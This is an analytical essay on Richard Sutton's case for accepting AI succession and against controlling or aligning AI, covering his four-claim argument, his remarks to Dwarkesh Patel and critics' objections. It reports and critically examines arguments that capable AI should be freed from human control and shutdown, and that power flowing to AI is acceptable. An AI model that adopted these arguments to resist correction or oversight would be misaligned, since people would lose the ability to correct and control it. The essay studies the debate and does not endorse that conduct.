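# Richard Sutton and other reinforcement-learning pioneers on succession to AI

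## What reinforcement learning is and what succession means

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), succession means the transfer of the leading role in the world, with its power and resources, from today's humans to AI or augmented humans. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, argues that succession is inevitable, that people should welcome it, and that they should stop trying to keep AI under central control. Many AI safety researchers reject some or all of these claims. A successionist thinks that succession would be good or that people should accept it. A conditional successionist accepts it only if the successors meet stated conditions.

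Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Andrew Barto for founding modern reinforcement learning, and the two wrote the field's standard textbook. He took a psychology degree at Stanford and a doctorate in computer science at the University of Massachusetts, then worked in industrial laboratories before moving to Alberta in 2003, according to the biography that accompanies a Stanford talk by Sutton (2023). The biography also calls him a libertarian, which fits the politics he brings to AI. Outside reinforcement learning, researchers know him best for "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay arguing that methods that scale with computing power eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. In July 2026 he left Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack's startup, to found Oak Lab, according to The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his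 own AI lab* (2026).

### Reward and return

Reinforcement learning is training in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns to get more of it. The agent may be a robot or a piece of software, and everything outside it counts as its world. At each step, the agent takes in an observation and chooses an action, and the world sends back a reward and the next observation. Sutton calls this exchange "experience", as Wang (2025) reports in *AI is entering its 'era of experience'*.

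An old exercise in reinforcement learning is to balance a pole on a moving cart. The observation is the cart's position and the pole's angle, the action is a push to the left or right, and the reward is 1 for every step the pole stays up. Nobody tells the program which push is correct, so it has to find out by trying. *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), an NUS News report on a lecture Sutton gave in Singapore, gives this as the defining feature of the method.

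An agent that grabbed whatever reward lay nearest would often do badly later, so its target is the return, the discounted sum of future rewards:

G = R1 + γR2 + γ²R3 + ...

Here R1 is the next reward, R2 is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the further off they are. If the pole never falls, the reward is 1 at every step, and with γ at 0.99 the return is G = 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + .... Everything after the first term is the whole series multiplied by 0.99, so G = 1 + 0.99G, which gives G = 1/0.01 = 100. If the pole falls after 100 steps, the return is only about 63. With γ at 0.9, the return is only 10 even if the pole never falls, and rewards 100 steps ahead hardly count.

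The agent cannot know its return in advance, so it learns to estimate it. The estimate is its value function, and its rule for choosing actions is its policy. Sutton's best-known invention, temporal-difference learning, corrects each estimate using the next one. Suppose the agent values its present position at 80, pushes the cart, collects a reward of 1 and lands in a wobbly position that it values at 60. The new estimate for the earlier position is 1 + 0.99 × 60, or about 60, so the agent lowers its value from 80 toward 60 without waiting to see whether the pole falls.

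Sutton thinks this scheme captures goals in general. He told his Stanford audience that goals are "well formulated as maximizing an externally received number", one of several insights into intelligence, some of which he warned they might find unproven or wrong. In the pole exercise, the number came from a rule, written by an engineer, that gave the agent 1 per step. An agent that found another way to keep receiving 1s would have done equally well by this measure.

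### Learning from experience and learning from human data

Most of today's prominent AI systems first learn from human data. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, starts by learning to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text written by people. Learning from experience, by contrast, means learning from the consequences of one's own actions. Google DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaGo started from records of games between human players, while its successor AlphaZero had only the rules and its own play. When the hosts of the Sequoia Capital podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* asked Sutton about AlphaZero, he said the result had vindicated him but could have gone either way, because prior knowledge can help.

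He draws the contrast most sharply in *Richard Sutton*, his conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He told Patel that a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and that in ordinary operation it gets no feedback on whether its response was the right one. Patel objected that predicting the next word and adjusting to the surprise is a prediction with feedback, and that a model that wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely has the goal of solving the problems. Sutton gave some ground on mathematics, where a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but said the physical world is different because there one has to learn the consequences.

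The exchange shows that the distinction applies within current systems as well as between them. Developers already add reinforcement learning on top of language models, with rewards for correct proofs or working code, so these models do learn something from their own attempts. They mostly lack continual learning, in which an agent keeps updating its weights, the numbers in which a network stores what it has learned, for as long as it operates. Sutton complained to Sequoia Capital that once a company releases a language model, "the weights never change".

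### Alignment and control

Alignment means making an AI's goals and conduct fit what people intend or value. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, describes the aim, in Patel's summary (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), as a superintelligence that does what we ask in the way we mean it. A superintelligence is an AI much more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Control is people's lasting ability to correct, limit or shut down an AI, whatever its goals. In NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asks how anyone could "retain power forever over entities more powerful than human beings".

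Solving alignment would leave open who is in charge. An AI might share people's values in every detail and still be impossible for anyone to switch off, while one that wants things no person wants might have a working off switch. In *AI #197*, an issue of his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point about "handover", a word now common for giving the future over to AI. He opposes handover but expects very strong forces to push toward it even if the superintelligence is aligned.

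Sutton questions both alignment and control. Rifat recounts in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that, at a Toronto conference, Sutton called it arrogant to presume that human objectives are the best ones and said that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. But he was content to leave systems such as self-driving vehicles as tools.

### Four things that people call succession

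The word covers outcomes that differ enormously for the people living through them.

One is rule by AI, in which machines hold most of the power and people live on. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who expects this. He told her it was not his preferred outcome but was much better than his greatest fear, "that we might all die". Russell describes how this could happen gradually. An office worker teaches an AI to do his job, the same thing happens at every level of companies and governments, and people's own abilities decline as they rely on the machines.

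A second outcome is merger, in which people add machine intelligence to their own minds or move their minds into computers, and these transformed humans take the leading role. Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that much of Silicon Valley hopes for this. Torres contends that the fashionable label "AI successionism" hides this hope, because many people who want transformed humans to supersede the biological species reject handing the world to separate machines. If everyone took part, merger would end today's biological humanity, but people would not necessarily die in the ordinary sense.

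Replacement goes further than rule by AI, because machines carry on civilization in humanity's place. Torres quotes a definition of this kind from the journalist Sigal Samuel, writing for Vox, in which successionists regard AI as humanity's "rightful heir" and would hand over the world even if that meant extinction. Replacement doesn't require extinction, since some people could remain alive in a world that no longer belongs to them.

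Extinction means that everybody dies, as in Russell's fast scenario, where powerful machines decide that people are a threat and remove them. Extinction need not involve a successor that a successionist would recognize. For example, a machine that killed everyone and then broke down would leave no civilization behind.

Sutton's words clearly cover the first two. He told Patel that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable", and that the most intelligent things around would gain resources and power over time. The first phrase includes both machines and humans who merge with them. The idea of merging had already appeared in Amii's *Richard Sutton’s AI Week Keynote* (2022), which gave the goal of AI research as understanding intelligence well enough to "create (or become) beings of greater intelligence". His second claim is about who will hold power, and it leaves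 open whether people will still be around.

Sutton comes close to predicting that AI will replace humans but does not commit himself. He expects a future in which AIs design other AIs, and in which the beings that matter may no longer reproduce as humans, animals and plants do. When Patel asked how we should feel about more capable future humans, Sutton compared the situation to Neanderthals giving rise to *Homo sapiens*. Neanderthals no longer exist, but he was restating the question and did not present the comparison as a forecast.

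Sutton did not recommend extinction in his interview with Patel. He said there that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people. According to China Daily's *图灵奖获得者萨顿：AI如何理解死亡* (2026), he said in Shanghai in July 2026 that humans and AI can coexist only through mutual respect. These statements describe how the transition ought to go. Nothing in his argument that succession is inevitable would make it go that way, and he acknowledged to Patel that bad outcomes are possible.

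### Where the idea comes from

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, set out most of this in *Mind Children* in 1988. As the title suggests, he saw intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, which would inherit its culture but not its genes. He expected them to work for people at first and later pursue their own interests while humanity faded away, a prospect that did not trouble him much. The book also describes merger with machines. In its most famous passage, a robot surgeon copies a conscious patient's brain into a computer, layer by layer, until the mind is running on the machine and no longer needs the body.

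Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who also worked on reinforcement learning, reached a similar view. Around 1990 he was designing agents with a kind of artificial curiosity, which learn a model of their world and earn reward for seeking out what the model cannot yet predict. He later became famous for the long short-term memory network, developed with Sepp Hochreiter. Humans, he says, will not remain "the crown of creation". He regards humanity as a stepping stone in the universe's progress toward greater complexity. He expects the most advanced AIs to spread into space, where most of the resources are, and to take roughly as much interest in people as people take in ants. On this view, humans could survive but would no longer be important.

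Sutton's own statements on the subject run over at least four years:

- April 2022: AI Week, Alberta, the keynote that Amii published
- 2023: Absolutely Interdisciplinary, Toronto, the session that Rifat describes
- 2023: World Artificial Intelligence Conference, Shanghai, which a post on Binance summarizes
- 9 August 2024: podcast, The Trajectory's *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place* (2024)
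- 5 March 2025: prg.ai meetup, Prague, Sutton (2025), in *Intelligence, Cooperation, and Human Flourishing*
- 2025: Upper Bound, Edmonton, Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025)
- 6 June 2025: National University of Singapore, the lecture that NUS News covered
- 2025: conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, in a summary by the blogger yfgit2012
- 11 September 2025: Inclusion Conference, Shanghai, Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025)
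- 26 September 2025: Dwarkesh Patel's podcast
- 10 February 2026: Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics, Los Angeles, Sutton (2026), in *The future of AI*
- July 2026: World Artificial Intelligence Conference, Shanghai, which China Daily covered

The Tech's account of Sutton's MIT lecture on 13 May 2026, *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), covers only how to build a learning agent, not succession. English-language news from August to December 2026 appears to contain no further statement from him on succession.

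## Sutton's case for accepting succession

Sutton's prediction of succession and his advice to welcome it are separate claims. He told an Edmonton audience in 2025 that he spends his days programming, "in the scientific trenches", and that philosophy is a hobby, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. Still, he has made the case for welcoming succession many times, and he gave a short version in the last twelve minutes of his conversation with Patel in September 2025.

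### The prediction

He told Patel that four claims, taken together, make succession "sort of inevitable":

1. No government or organization gives humanity a dominant, unified point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

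Earlier that month he had made the same four claims in a speech in Shanghai, described in the Shanghai government report as "tenets of realistic AI prognostication."

The claim about disagreement concerns who could stop the rest from happening. A world government could ban research on superintelligence, and so could a treaty that every capable country kept. Sutton broke off before finishing the thought, but he seems to mean that nobody has that authority, so a country or company that gave up the research would only leave it to others. According to Xinmin Evening News (2025), which covered the Shanghai speech, he added that no single view of how the world should work can override the rest. This could mean that no view is strong enough to win, or that none deserves to. His prediction requires only the first. The second matters more for his objection to aligning AI with human goals, since he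 asks, as Rifat reports from Toronto, who should have the authority to define those goals.

Sutton is confident about the science. He gave Patel no argument that researchers will succeed, and his confidence seems to come from his own research. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast with his Oak Lab co-founder, he said that a complete mind was "within reach" because computers are now so fast and researchers already have "inklings" of how to do every step. He doesn't expect language models to get there, and he puts fluent use of language at a quarter of intelligence at most. So a person can think chatbots are close to their limit and still accept the prediction, as Sutton does.

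He also did not explain why researchers would go past human level, but his other remarks suggest a reason. Machines get cheaper to run and are easy to copy. He told Sequoia Capital that if computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows roughly a hundredfold in ten years (about 6.7 doublings). His example was electricity use, where a mind that needs 2,000 watts today would need 20 in ten years. He also expects developers to copy an intelligent robot instead of teaching each new one from scratch. If someone builds a machine equal to one person and the trend holds, the same budget will run a hundred such machines ten years later, each starting with everything the original had learned. On this reasoning, nothing about human level would make progress stop there.

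The conclusion depends most heavily on the claim about power. If superintelligent machines existed, people could still own and direct them. Sutton thinks this would not last, and in Shanghai he described the flow of power to the most intelligent agents as natural. He does not say whether people would hand decisions to machines that decide better or machines would seize control, though he appears to have the peaceful route in mind. At the Toronto session that Rifat describes, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google objected to equating intelligence with dominance, and said history has virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed, and said he was trying to develop approaches that avoid dominance.

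Sutton concludes that today's humans will lose the leading role because agents more intelligent than them will exist, power will move toward those agents, and nobody can prevent either development. Augmented humans also count as successors, since his claim about power depends only on how intelligent agents are, whatever they are made of. This makes his forecast more likely to come true but also vaguer, because a society of enhanced people who govern themselves would confirm it just as well as one where machines govern everybody. Xinmin Evening News reports his Shanghai conclusion more narrowly, saying that replacement by AI is inevitable, although its list of his principles mentions humans augmented by superintelligence.

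Patel accepted all four claims and the conclusion. He and Sutton parted only over how people should feel about it.

### When he expects it

None of the four claims includes a date, but Sutton has given dates elsewhere for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of what people can do. According to BetaKit, he put the chance of something resembling AGI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040. If he is sure that it will come eventually, as the prediction implies, the other half of his probability lies after 2040. His figures also imply that if AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, it has a one in three chance of arriving in the following decade, because 25 of the remaining 75 percentage points fall there.

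*重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (Jin, 2026), a July 2026 interview for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes Sutton as giving 2040 as the median estimate for the arrival of general intelligence, perhaps as early as 2030 or as late as 2060. As printed, this is the industry's median and not expressly his own, though he had earlier given even odds for the same year. If he shares the estimate, the progress of the intervening year did not lead him to bring the date forward.

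Superintelligence would come later still, judging by what Sutton said in Singapore in June 2025. NUS News reports that he likened AI development to a marathon and expected superintelligent agents to take several decades. He thought it would take even longer for such agents to design and replicate things without prompting. But Xinmin Evening News reported that, in a Shanghai speech three months later, he said superintelligence would "soon" leave today's humans far behind. One of the reporters may have compressed what he said.

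The difference affects how alarming the prediction is. Patel was worried partly about "this level of power being attained this fast". People could adapt much more easily to a succession over several decades than to one over a few years. Sutton could have answered Patel by citing his own distant dates, but he did not.

### The universe from dust to design

Although Sutton granted Patel that succession could turn out badly, he encouraged people to think positively about it.

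Sutton's first reason was self-knowledge. He said that people have tried for thousands of years to understand themselves and to think better, and that finding out what intelligence is would be a great success for science and the humanities. He made the same point in Edmonton, saying that nobody should see AI as "a new and alien thing", according to BetaKit. This is a good reason to welcome the discovery but a weaker one to welcome what follows from it, just as a biologist can be proud of working out how a virus spreads without wanting it to spread.

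Sutton then asked Patel to stop thinking as a human and take "the point of view of the universe". He sees four great stages in its history. It begins with dust, which forms stars. Stars make planets, where life can arise, and living things are now creating designed entities. He thinks people should be proud of their part in this.

Sutton focuses on the transition from life to design. Humans, animals and plants are replicators, meaning that they can make copies of themselves without understanding how the copies work. Two parents can produce an intelligent child while knowing nothing about how intelligence arises. An engineer understands how a design works and can therefore change it deliberately, in many more ways and much faster than breeding allows. Buildings and tools are also designed, but AIs are the first designed objects that might be able to design things themselves, which is why Sutton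 thinks design could take over from replication. BetaKit reports that in Edmonton he described creating such machines as part of humanity's role in the universe.

This claim fits awkwardly with his own views on how to build AI. He wants agents that learn from experience, and he told Sequoia Capital that no one can say in advance which abstractions, or general concepts, such an agent should use. They depend on the world it is in, so it has to learn them. Its designers would then understand the learning procedure but not necessarily the mind that results, which makes them more like parents than Sutton's contrast suggests.

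Sutton raised a related difficulty in his conversation with Patel. A digital mind might send a copy of itself to the other side of the planet to learn something new, then absorb the results. He warned that the returning data could contain viruses or hidden goals, and that "you can lose your mind this way". If a designed mind cannot safely read what its own copy has learned, people would presumably struggle to do so too.

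### Kinship as a choice

Sutton told Patel that we can choose whether to regard the successors we make as family. We can call AIs our offspring, feel proud of them and celebrate their achievements, or we can say that they are not us and be horrified. He admitted that this is strange, because people hold such feelings so strongly that they hardly seem like a choice.

He has often compared AIs with children. A *Wall Street Journal* essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, quotes him asking whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. In July 2026 he told reporters about a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing, a joint project of a Chinese company and the Openmind Research Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded. It aims to build robots sturdy enough to learn by trial and error for months, as toddlers do over years. In Jin's rendering of his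 words, the hope is to treat the robots as individuals with the potential to grow, raise them until their minds mature, and bring them into human society to serve it. That last aim stretches his comparison, since people don't usually raise children to serve.

Patel objected that kinship does little to justify handing power to AIs. Nazis were human, he said, and if we thought the next generation would be Nazis, we would be quite concerned about handing power to them. So even someone who considers AIs family has to ask what they will be like. He also worried that people may not fully understand AIs and that AIs might gain power very fast.

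Sutton answered that most people have little influence over what happens anyway. They don't decide who controls atom bombs or nation states, and even as a citizen he often feels that states are out of control. He did not try to show that kinship would reassure anyone. His reply weakens the picture of humanity handing over its power, since most individuals have none to hand over. But it does not answer the worry about Nazis. People in a dictatorship have no say in who rules them, but it still matters enormously to them whether the next ruler is mild or murderous.

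Sutton then said that much depends on how one feels about change. People who think the present is very good will distrust change, but he thinks the present is "pretty bad". Humanity's record may be the best there has been, he said, but it is far from perfect, so he is open to something else. Patel replied that the kind of change matters. The Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and a Russian who saw that the tsar was governing badly would still have wanted to know what change he was supporting. Sutton partly conceded the point and agreed that people should be concerned about the future and try to make it good.

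### Entitlement and voluntary change

He put a limit on that concern, though. He wants people to avoid "entitlement", the feeling that because we were here first, things should always go our way. He asked Patel how much control one species on one planet should have over the future. He would rather people worked on what they can affect, such as their own lives and families. He considers it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future evolve the way one wants, because other people want something different and the result is conflict.

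This charge is fair against someone who wants to set the galaxy's values for the next million years. It is much weaker against someone who fears AI will harm her children, because keeping one's family safe is the kind of local goal Sutton recommends. Patel had not asked for control over everything that would follow. He compared AI developers to parents, who should not plan for a son to become president but do try to give him sound values in case he ends up with power.

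Sutton asked whether there are any universal values that everyone could agree on. Patel didn't think so, but he pointed out that parents teach their children honesty without first settling what true morality is, and he thought this might be a reasonable target for AI too. Sutton accepted the idea of general principles and included his wish for change to be voluntary, which he called "a very important point". He said that children will still develop values that seem strange to their parents, and that things will evolve.

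It is hard to see how succession could be both voluntary and inevitable. A person can choose whether to augment her mind or let a machine manage her savings. But if power goes to the most intelligent agents regardless, she loses influence by refusing and does not prevent the shift. Every step might then be voluntary, while the overall result is something many people never agreed to and would have rejected.

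Sutton also doesn't say what people should do if the change is not voluntary. The Trajectory interviewed him for a series called "The Worthy Successor", a name that suggests some successors would be unworthy. Someone who accepts succession only under certain conditions would not accept those. When he spoke with Patel, Sutton expressed a hope about how the change will go but did not make his acceptance depend on it.

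In practice he asks very little of ordinary people. In July 2026, reporters in Shanghai asked what advice he had for those who do not work on AI but whose lives it will shape. According to Jin, he said young people should build a body of knowledge they understand deeply, think for themselves, and write a page of notes every day.

### From what will happen to what people should welcome

The four claims give no reason to welcome succession. People know they will die, and few conclude that they should look forward to it. If no one can prevent succession, it follows at most that preparing for it makes more sense than wasting effort trying to prevent it.

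In the abstract for his February 2026 talk in Los Angeles, Sutton writes that one can view AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, "in which case" people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". To get from the factual claim to the recommendation, he needs a further premise, roughly that a step that makes the universe more intelligent or more interesting is good even if humans lose their place because of it.

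In a *Wall Street Journal* essay excerpted by Slashdot, the writer asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton replied that there is nothing "sacred about human DNA" and that most species eventually go extinct. He said humans are the most interesting part of the universe right now, but he could imagine a time when they no longer are. If humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he thought "it would be OK".

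He put an "if" in front of this, and he did not say that humans are holding the universe back. But his answer shows that he would value human survival only so far as it makes the universe as a whole better. That is a claim about value, so no discovery about computers or learning algorithms could establish it. A woman who loves her grandchildren for their own sake can accept all four claims and still reject it.

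Sutton's low opinion of humanity's record suggests a more modest premise, that AI would run things better than people have. People could accept this without taking the universe's point of view, but they would still need evidence about the successors, and Sutton offers evidence only about humans. As Patel argued about the tsar, the present can be bad without its replacement being better.

### How his wording has changed since 2023

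Sutton gave his talk "AI Succession" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2023. According to the post on Binance, he argued that trying to control or stop succession is futile, and that people should recognize it as inevitable and develop a reasonable plan for transferring power to AI. The post is unreliable on details, since it confuses this plan with the Alberta Plan, which Sutton explained to Sequoia Capital is a twelve-step program of research on learning agents. But its main points match what he said in Toronto the same year. According to Rifat, he suggested there that AIs might become our "successors", that humans should not resist their rise, and that humanity is not the final form of being.

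In Sutton's four-step argument of 2025, power flows to the most intelligent agents by itself, without a planned transfer. His 2026 talk in Los Angeles is milder still. In the abstract, he refers to a "next big step" but not to succession or successors, and he recommends an attitude toward AI without saying who will end up in charge.

This may have more to do with his audiences than with a change of mind. In Los Angeles he was speaking at the launch of a program on AI for science, whereas Patel had asked him specifically about succession. The abstract doesn't contradict the four claims. Sutton had also expressed some of what sounds moderate in 2025 two years earlier in Toronto, where he said that people would inevitably augment their own abilities with technology and compared future AIs to citizens who live peacefully alongside others with different goals.

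The Toronto panel also left more room for choice than the word "inevitable" suggests. According to Rifat, the panelists agreed that technological progress can look inevitable, but that history is full of unforeseen downturns, so culture and individual decisions can have consequences. If Sutton accepts this, it helps explain why he tries to persuade people. He thinks some kind of succession is certain, but which kind may still depend on what people do.

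He has been less consistent about how good the result will be. In Singapore in June 2025 he called it an "unalloyed good" for the world, according to NUS News. Three months later he told Patel that bad outcomes were possible. These statements conflict if they refer to the same thing, but he may have meant in Singapore that intelligence itself is good and with Patel that people could still handle the transition badly.

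In the 2026 podcast, Alfred Lin of Sequoia Capital asked Sutton whether humans would become irrelevant if everything went right at Oak Lab. "I don't think that's true at all," Sutton replied, and said the world would become more exciting and interesting for humans. He thought large language models were the ones at risk. Sutton was talking about the success of his own company to investors with whom he had discussed funding that day, so his answer may not extend to the distant future he described to the *Wall Street Journal*. Even if it does, the two statements are compatible, because the world could become more interesting to people while they became a less important part of it.

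## Sutton's case against controlling AI

Sutton thinks people should not try to keep control of AI for as long as they can. Someone could accept his whole forecast and still disagree. Sutton wants to replace what he calls "centralized control" with "decentralized cooperation", an order in which agents with different goals deal with one another for mutual benefit and no central authority sets the goals.

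### What he counts as centralized control

He gave examples at the Edmonton conference on 22 May 2025. Between them, BetaKit and Hemmadi (2025), in *Sutton warns of risk of ‘centralized control of AI’*, report four:

- letters calling for a pause in AI development
- aligning AI to people's goals
- limits on computing power
- safety requirements

Pauses, computing limits and safety requirements restrict the people who build AI, while alignment shapes the AI itself. Alignment doesn't require a central authority, since two companies can train assistants to different standards and let customers choose. When Sutton objects to alignment as central control, he could mean that one authority would end up setting the goals of everybody's AI, or that setting a capable mind's goals is domination, whoever does it. He has argued for both, and a person can accept either without the other.

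Decentralized cooperation is similarly ambiguous. Hemmadi describes it as cooperation among researchers who pursue their own AI goals, while BetaKit extends it to machines with their own goals. One could easily let researchers pursue their own goals without letting machines do so.

Sutton also opposes regulation in general, at least for now. When a reporter in Heidelberg asked him in September 2025 about an expert group's proposal for a United Nations framework for artificial general intelligence, he strongly opposed it, according to BTA's *2024 Turing Award Winner Sutton* (2025). He said it was "far too early" and that he wanted "permissionless innovation", in which people can try things without first asking an authority. He also said he did not know how anyone could regulate something genuinely intelligent. The objection that it is too early would no longer apply once the field matures,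 but his other arguments would still count against regulation.

### Whose values

People disagree about religion, property, the treatment of animals and how much freedom to give up for safety. Anyone who aligns a powerful AI to "human values" therefore has to choose whose values to use, and the choice will affect people who would have chosen differently. The choice matters more as the AI becomes more capable. This is why Sutton asked in Toronto who should have the authority to define an AI's goals. Rifat reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who debated him there, agreed that this was a considerable challenge.

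In Heidelberg, Sutton asked the same question about control. "I am not in control. You are not in control. Who is in control?" he said, according to BTA. If people want someone to be in control, he said, it will be some government, maybe the American one, and maybe Donald Trump. People who talk about "humanity" keeping control of AI tend not to say who would exercise it. No body acts for humanity, so in practice particular officials or companies would have control. He thinks people want control because they are afraid of being controlled, and that they are trying to "grasp a control that we have never really had". The title of his interview with The Trajectory makes the same claim.

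The argument is a good reason not to give one superintelligence a complete plan for the world, but it is less relevant to narrower aims. Countries whose citizens disagree about God still have laws against murder and fraud, and an AI can refuse to help poison a reservoir without taking sides in most moral disputes.

Leaving AI unaligned would not remove the question of who chooses its goals either. In reinforcement learning, somebody has to decide what earns reward. In the pole-balancing task, for example, an engineer decided that the pole should stay up. If nobody discusses an agent's goals in public, they will most likely come from the company that built it. Sutton could reply that he wants many builders to choose many different goals. That is consistent with the rest of his view, but it works only while power stays spread among the builders, and he also predicts that power will move to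 the most intelligent agents.

### Why different goals can be an advantage

Sutton does not think a good society needs a common purpose. In Shanghai in September 2025, he said an economy runs best when people have different goals and abilities, Xinmin Evening News reports. If two travelers both want the last seat on a flight, one must lose. If one would rather have $300 and a later flight, they can make a deal that pleases both. A dentist and a roofer who look after each other's teeth and roofs will both do better than if each tried to do both jobs. They don't have to approve of each other's aims or even know them.

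He applies this to AI, arguing that an agent that wanted different things from people could still be a good partner for them as long as both sides gained. In Toronto he said that humans and AI do not have to be perfectly aligned, because people get along while disagreeing about a lot. According to NUS News, he told his Singapore audience that cooperation is "the source of all that is good in the world" and that central control would stifle it in the long run.

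He does not expect cooperation to happen without effort. In Edmonton he said that humans often "suck" at it, and in Shanghai he said that it is not always possible and that people must seek it, support it and build it into institutions. That last step is demanding. The dentist and the roofer rely on money, contracts and courts that have authority over them both. These institutions deter cheating without setting anyone's goals. Sutton does not seem to have said what institutions would do this for AI or who would run them.

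His fullest hint came in Singapore, where he said people should change the world AIs live in, not the AIs themselves. He argued that anyone brought up where cooperation makes no sense will refuse to cooperate, and he wants AI to find cooperation natural. This fits his work in reinforcement learning, since an agent that learns from consequences will learn different habits if different conduct is rewarded. But somebody has to arrange for the right conduct to be rewarded, and people would have to agree, at least roughly, on what the right conduct is, so this approach still runs into some of the disagreement about values.

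Sutton's Openmind Research Institute puts his ideas about research into practice by publishing everything freely, so that "no country can dominate and control" the results. Sutton said he was considering Singapore for its headquarters partly because researchers there do not have to sign agreements that keep their work from certain countries. The policy makes it much harder for one government to monopolize what Openmind discovers, but it also means that nobody could take a discovery back if it turned out to be dangerous.

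In Heidelberg, Sutton offered coral reefs and jungles as models because many forces compete in them and none completely dominates. He would be happy to live in such a world, and he thinks nations are in a similar state. He also thinks dystopia follows whenever one entity gains dominant control. But a reef is dangerous for most of its animals. The lack of a ruler keeps the reef varied but does not protect any particular fish. It is also unclear whether cooperation would protect people from far more capable agents.

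### Controlling AI and controlling people

In Edmonton, Sutton compared calls to control AI with attempts to control people through limits on speech, tariffs and economic sanctions. He found the arguments for both "eerily similar" and said fear drives both. He repeats the comparison in the abstract for his February 2026 talk in Los Angeles, where he writes "fear/safety" as if the two were one motive.

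Sutton worries about what happens to power after an authority receives it. An official asks for powers to prevent a danger, and the powers outlast it. A censor who starts with lies about a war can move on to criticism of the war. A tariff meant to shelter a new industry for a few years becomes hard to remove once the industry depends on it. Sutton told his Singapore audience that central authorities might abuse their power and become authoritarian, or else bring "a sort of sclerotic friction" into people's lives. An agency that decided who could train AI would have some power over every business that came to depend on AI. Sutton also thinks such control would drive a wedge between parties who could otherwise live together peacefully.

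He is right that this can happen, but a resemblance between two arguments does not show that either is wrong. Governments regulate aircraft and medicines because people reasonably fear crashes and poisons. Whether AI should be treated more like speech or more like aircraft depends largely on how much harm one mistake could do. Sutton has answered that only briefly in public. In March 2025 he told BetaKit that "the doomers are out of line and the concerns are overblown" (*New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*). In the same interview he said that people should worry about believing chatbots that make mistakes, but he blamed "people being gullible" rather than the technology. In Singapore he said more broadly that the dangers of AI are the fault of people, though it can still be sensible to restrict a thing because of what people do with it.

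Andrew Barto, who shared the Turing Award with Sutton, talks about safety more like an engineer. Weatherbed, in *Latest Turing Award winners again warn of AI dangers*, cites a *Financial Times* report in which both men warned that companies do not test their products thoroughly before release, which they compared to "building a bridge and testing it by having people use it". The individually attributed quotes are Barto's, including that releasing software to millions of people without safeguards "is not good engineering practice". If Sutton fully shares this view, he accepts that some safety work is necessary but objects to an authority imposing it.

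That would fit his own behavior. He told BetaKit that "we shouldn't be eager to make force-projecting AI" and that he would not work on military AI, a limit he keeps voluntarily. But this kind of restraint is hard to rely on, because a researcher who turns down a military contract cannot stop another researcher from signing it.

### Tools, citizens and servitude

In Toronto in 2023, Sutton asked whether AI must always be a tool or servant, or whether some AIs could be more like free individuals. A tool has the goals its owner gives it, and the owner is responsible for what it does. A citizen has her own goals, and the law limits only how she may pursue them.

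Sutton wants the second arrangement only for some AI. His exemption for self-driving vehicles is easy to accept, since nobody needs a car that chooses its own destination. Rifat's account includes no test for deciding which systems are tools and which might be citizens, and the two could be hard to tell apart. For example, a company might sell the same underlying model as a coding assistant and as a companion.

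Police can arrest citizens too, and courts can lock them up. If an AI had the standing of a citizen, people could still limit it after it had done harm, and perhaps confine it. But they would lose the right to do so in advance merely because of what it might do. That is a good rule among humans, partly because one person can rarely do irreparable damage before someone intervenes. Whether it would be a good rule for a superintelligence depends on whether people could stop it before it did such damage.

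Sutton's moral objection to control would apply even if control worked perfectly. He argues that if a machine has its own aims and can think about its situation as well as any person can, keeping it permanently under an owner's control would be slavery, however useful the machine was and whatever it was made of. Sutton told the Toronto audience that this question is not only for the distant future, because people will inevitably augment themselves with technology, and society will have to decide what freedom to allow "enhanced" beings. A rule that denied freedom to anyone above a certain level of intelligence would apply to these beings too.

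Controlling a machine is servitude only if its life can go well or badly for the machine itself. Sutton warns about "powerful" systems, but power does not settle which systems meet this condition. A chess program can beat every human player, yet nobody wrongs it by shutting it down. Someone who accepts that controlling machines that do meet the condition would be servitude could also conclude that nobody should build them, which would avoid both enslaving them and setting them free. Sutton could answer that somebody will build them anyway, but then his moral argument depends on his forecast being right.

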